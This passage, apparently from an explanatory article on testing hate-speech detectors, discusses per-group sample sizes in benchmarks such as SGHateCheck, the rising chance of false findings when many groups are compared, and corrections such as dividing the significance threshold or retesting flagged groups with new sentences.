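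If the labelling budget stays fixed, a longer list also means fewer examples for each group. SGHateCheck has 10,394 checked sentences for 14 groups in four languages, or about 186 per group in each language if they are spread evenly. Around 130 of those would be hateful, which is enough to detect a large weakness in a detector but not a small one.

The last drawback is that some of the gaps will be due to chance. If a detector treats every group equally and researchers compare each group with the others at the usual 5% significance level, each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding among k groups is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

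| Groups compared | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 7 (HateCheck) | 30% |
| 14 (SGHateCheck) | 51% |
| 34 (HateBench) | 83% |
| 125 (Fasching and Lelkes) | 99.8% |

With 600 descriptors, researchers should expect about 30 false findings. This figure is approximate because comparisons between groups in one test aren't fully independent.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, but this makes real gaps harder to detect. Telling a 5% miss rate from a 10% one takes about 430 hateful texts per group for a single comparison, but roughly 770 with 14 comparisons. An approach that needs less data is to use the long list to find groups on which the detector seems to do badly, then write new sentences about those groups and test them again. If the detector still does worst on older people in the second test, chance is a much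 less likely explanation.
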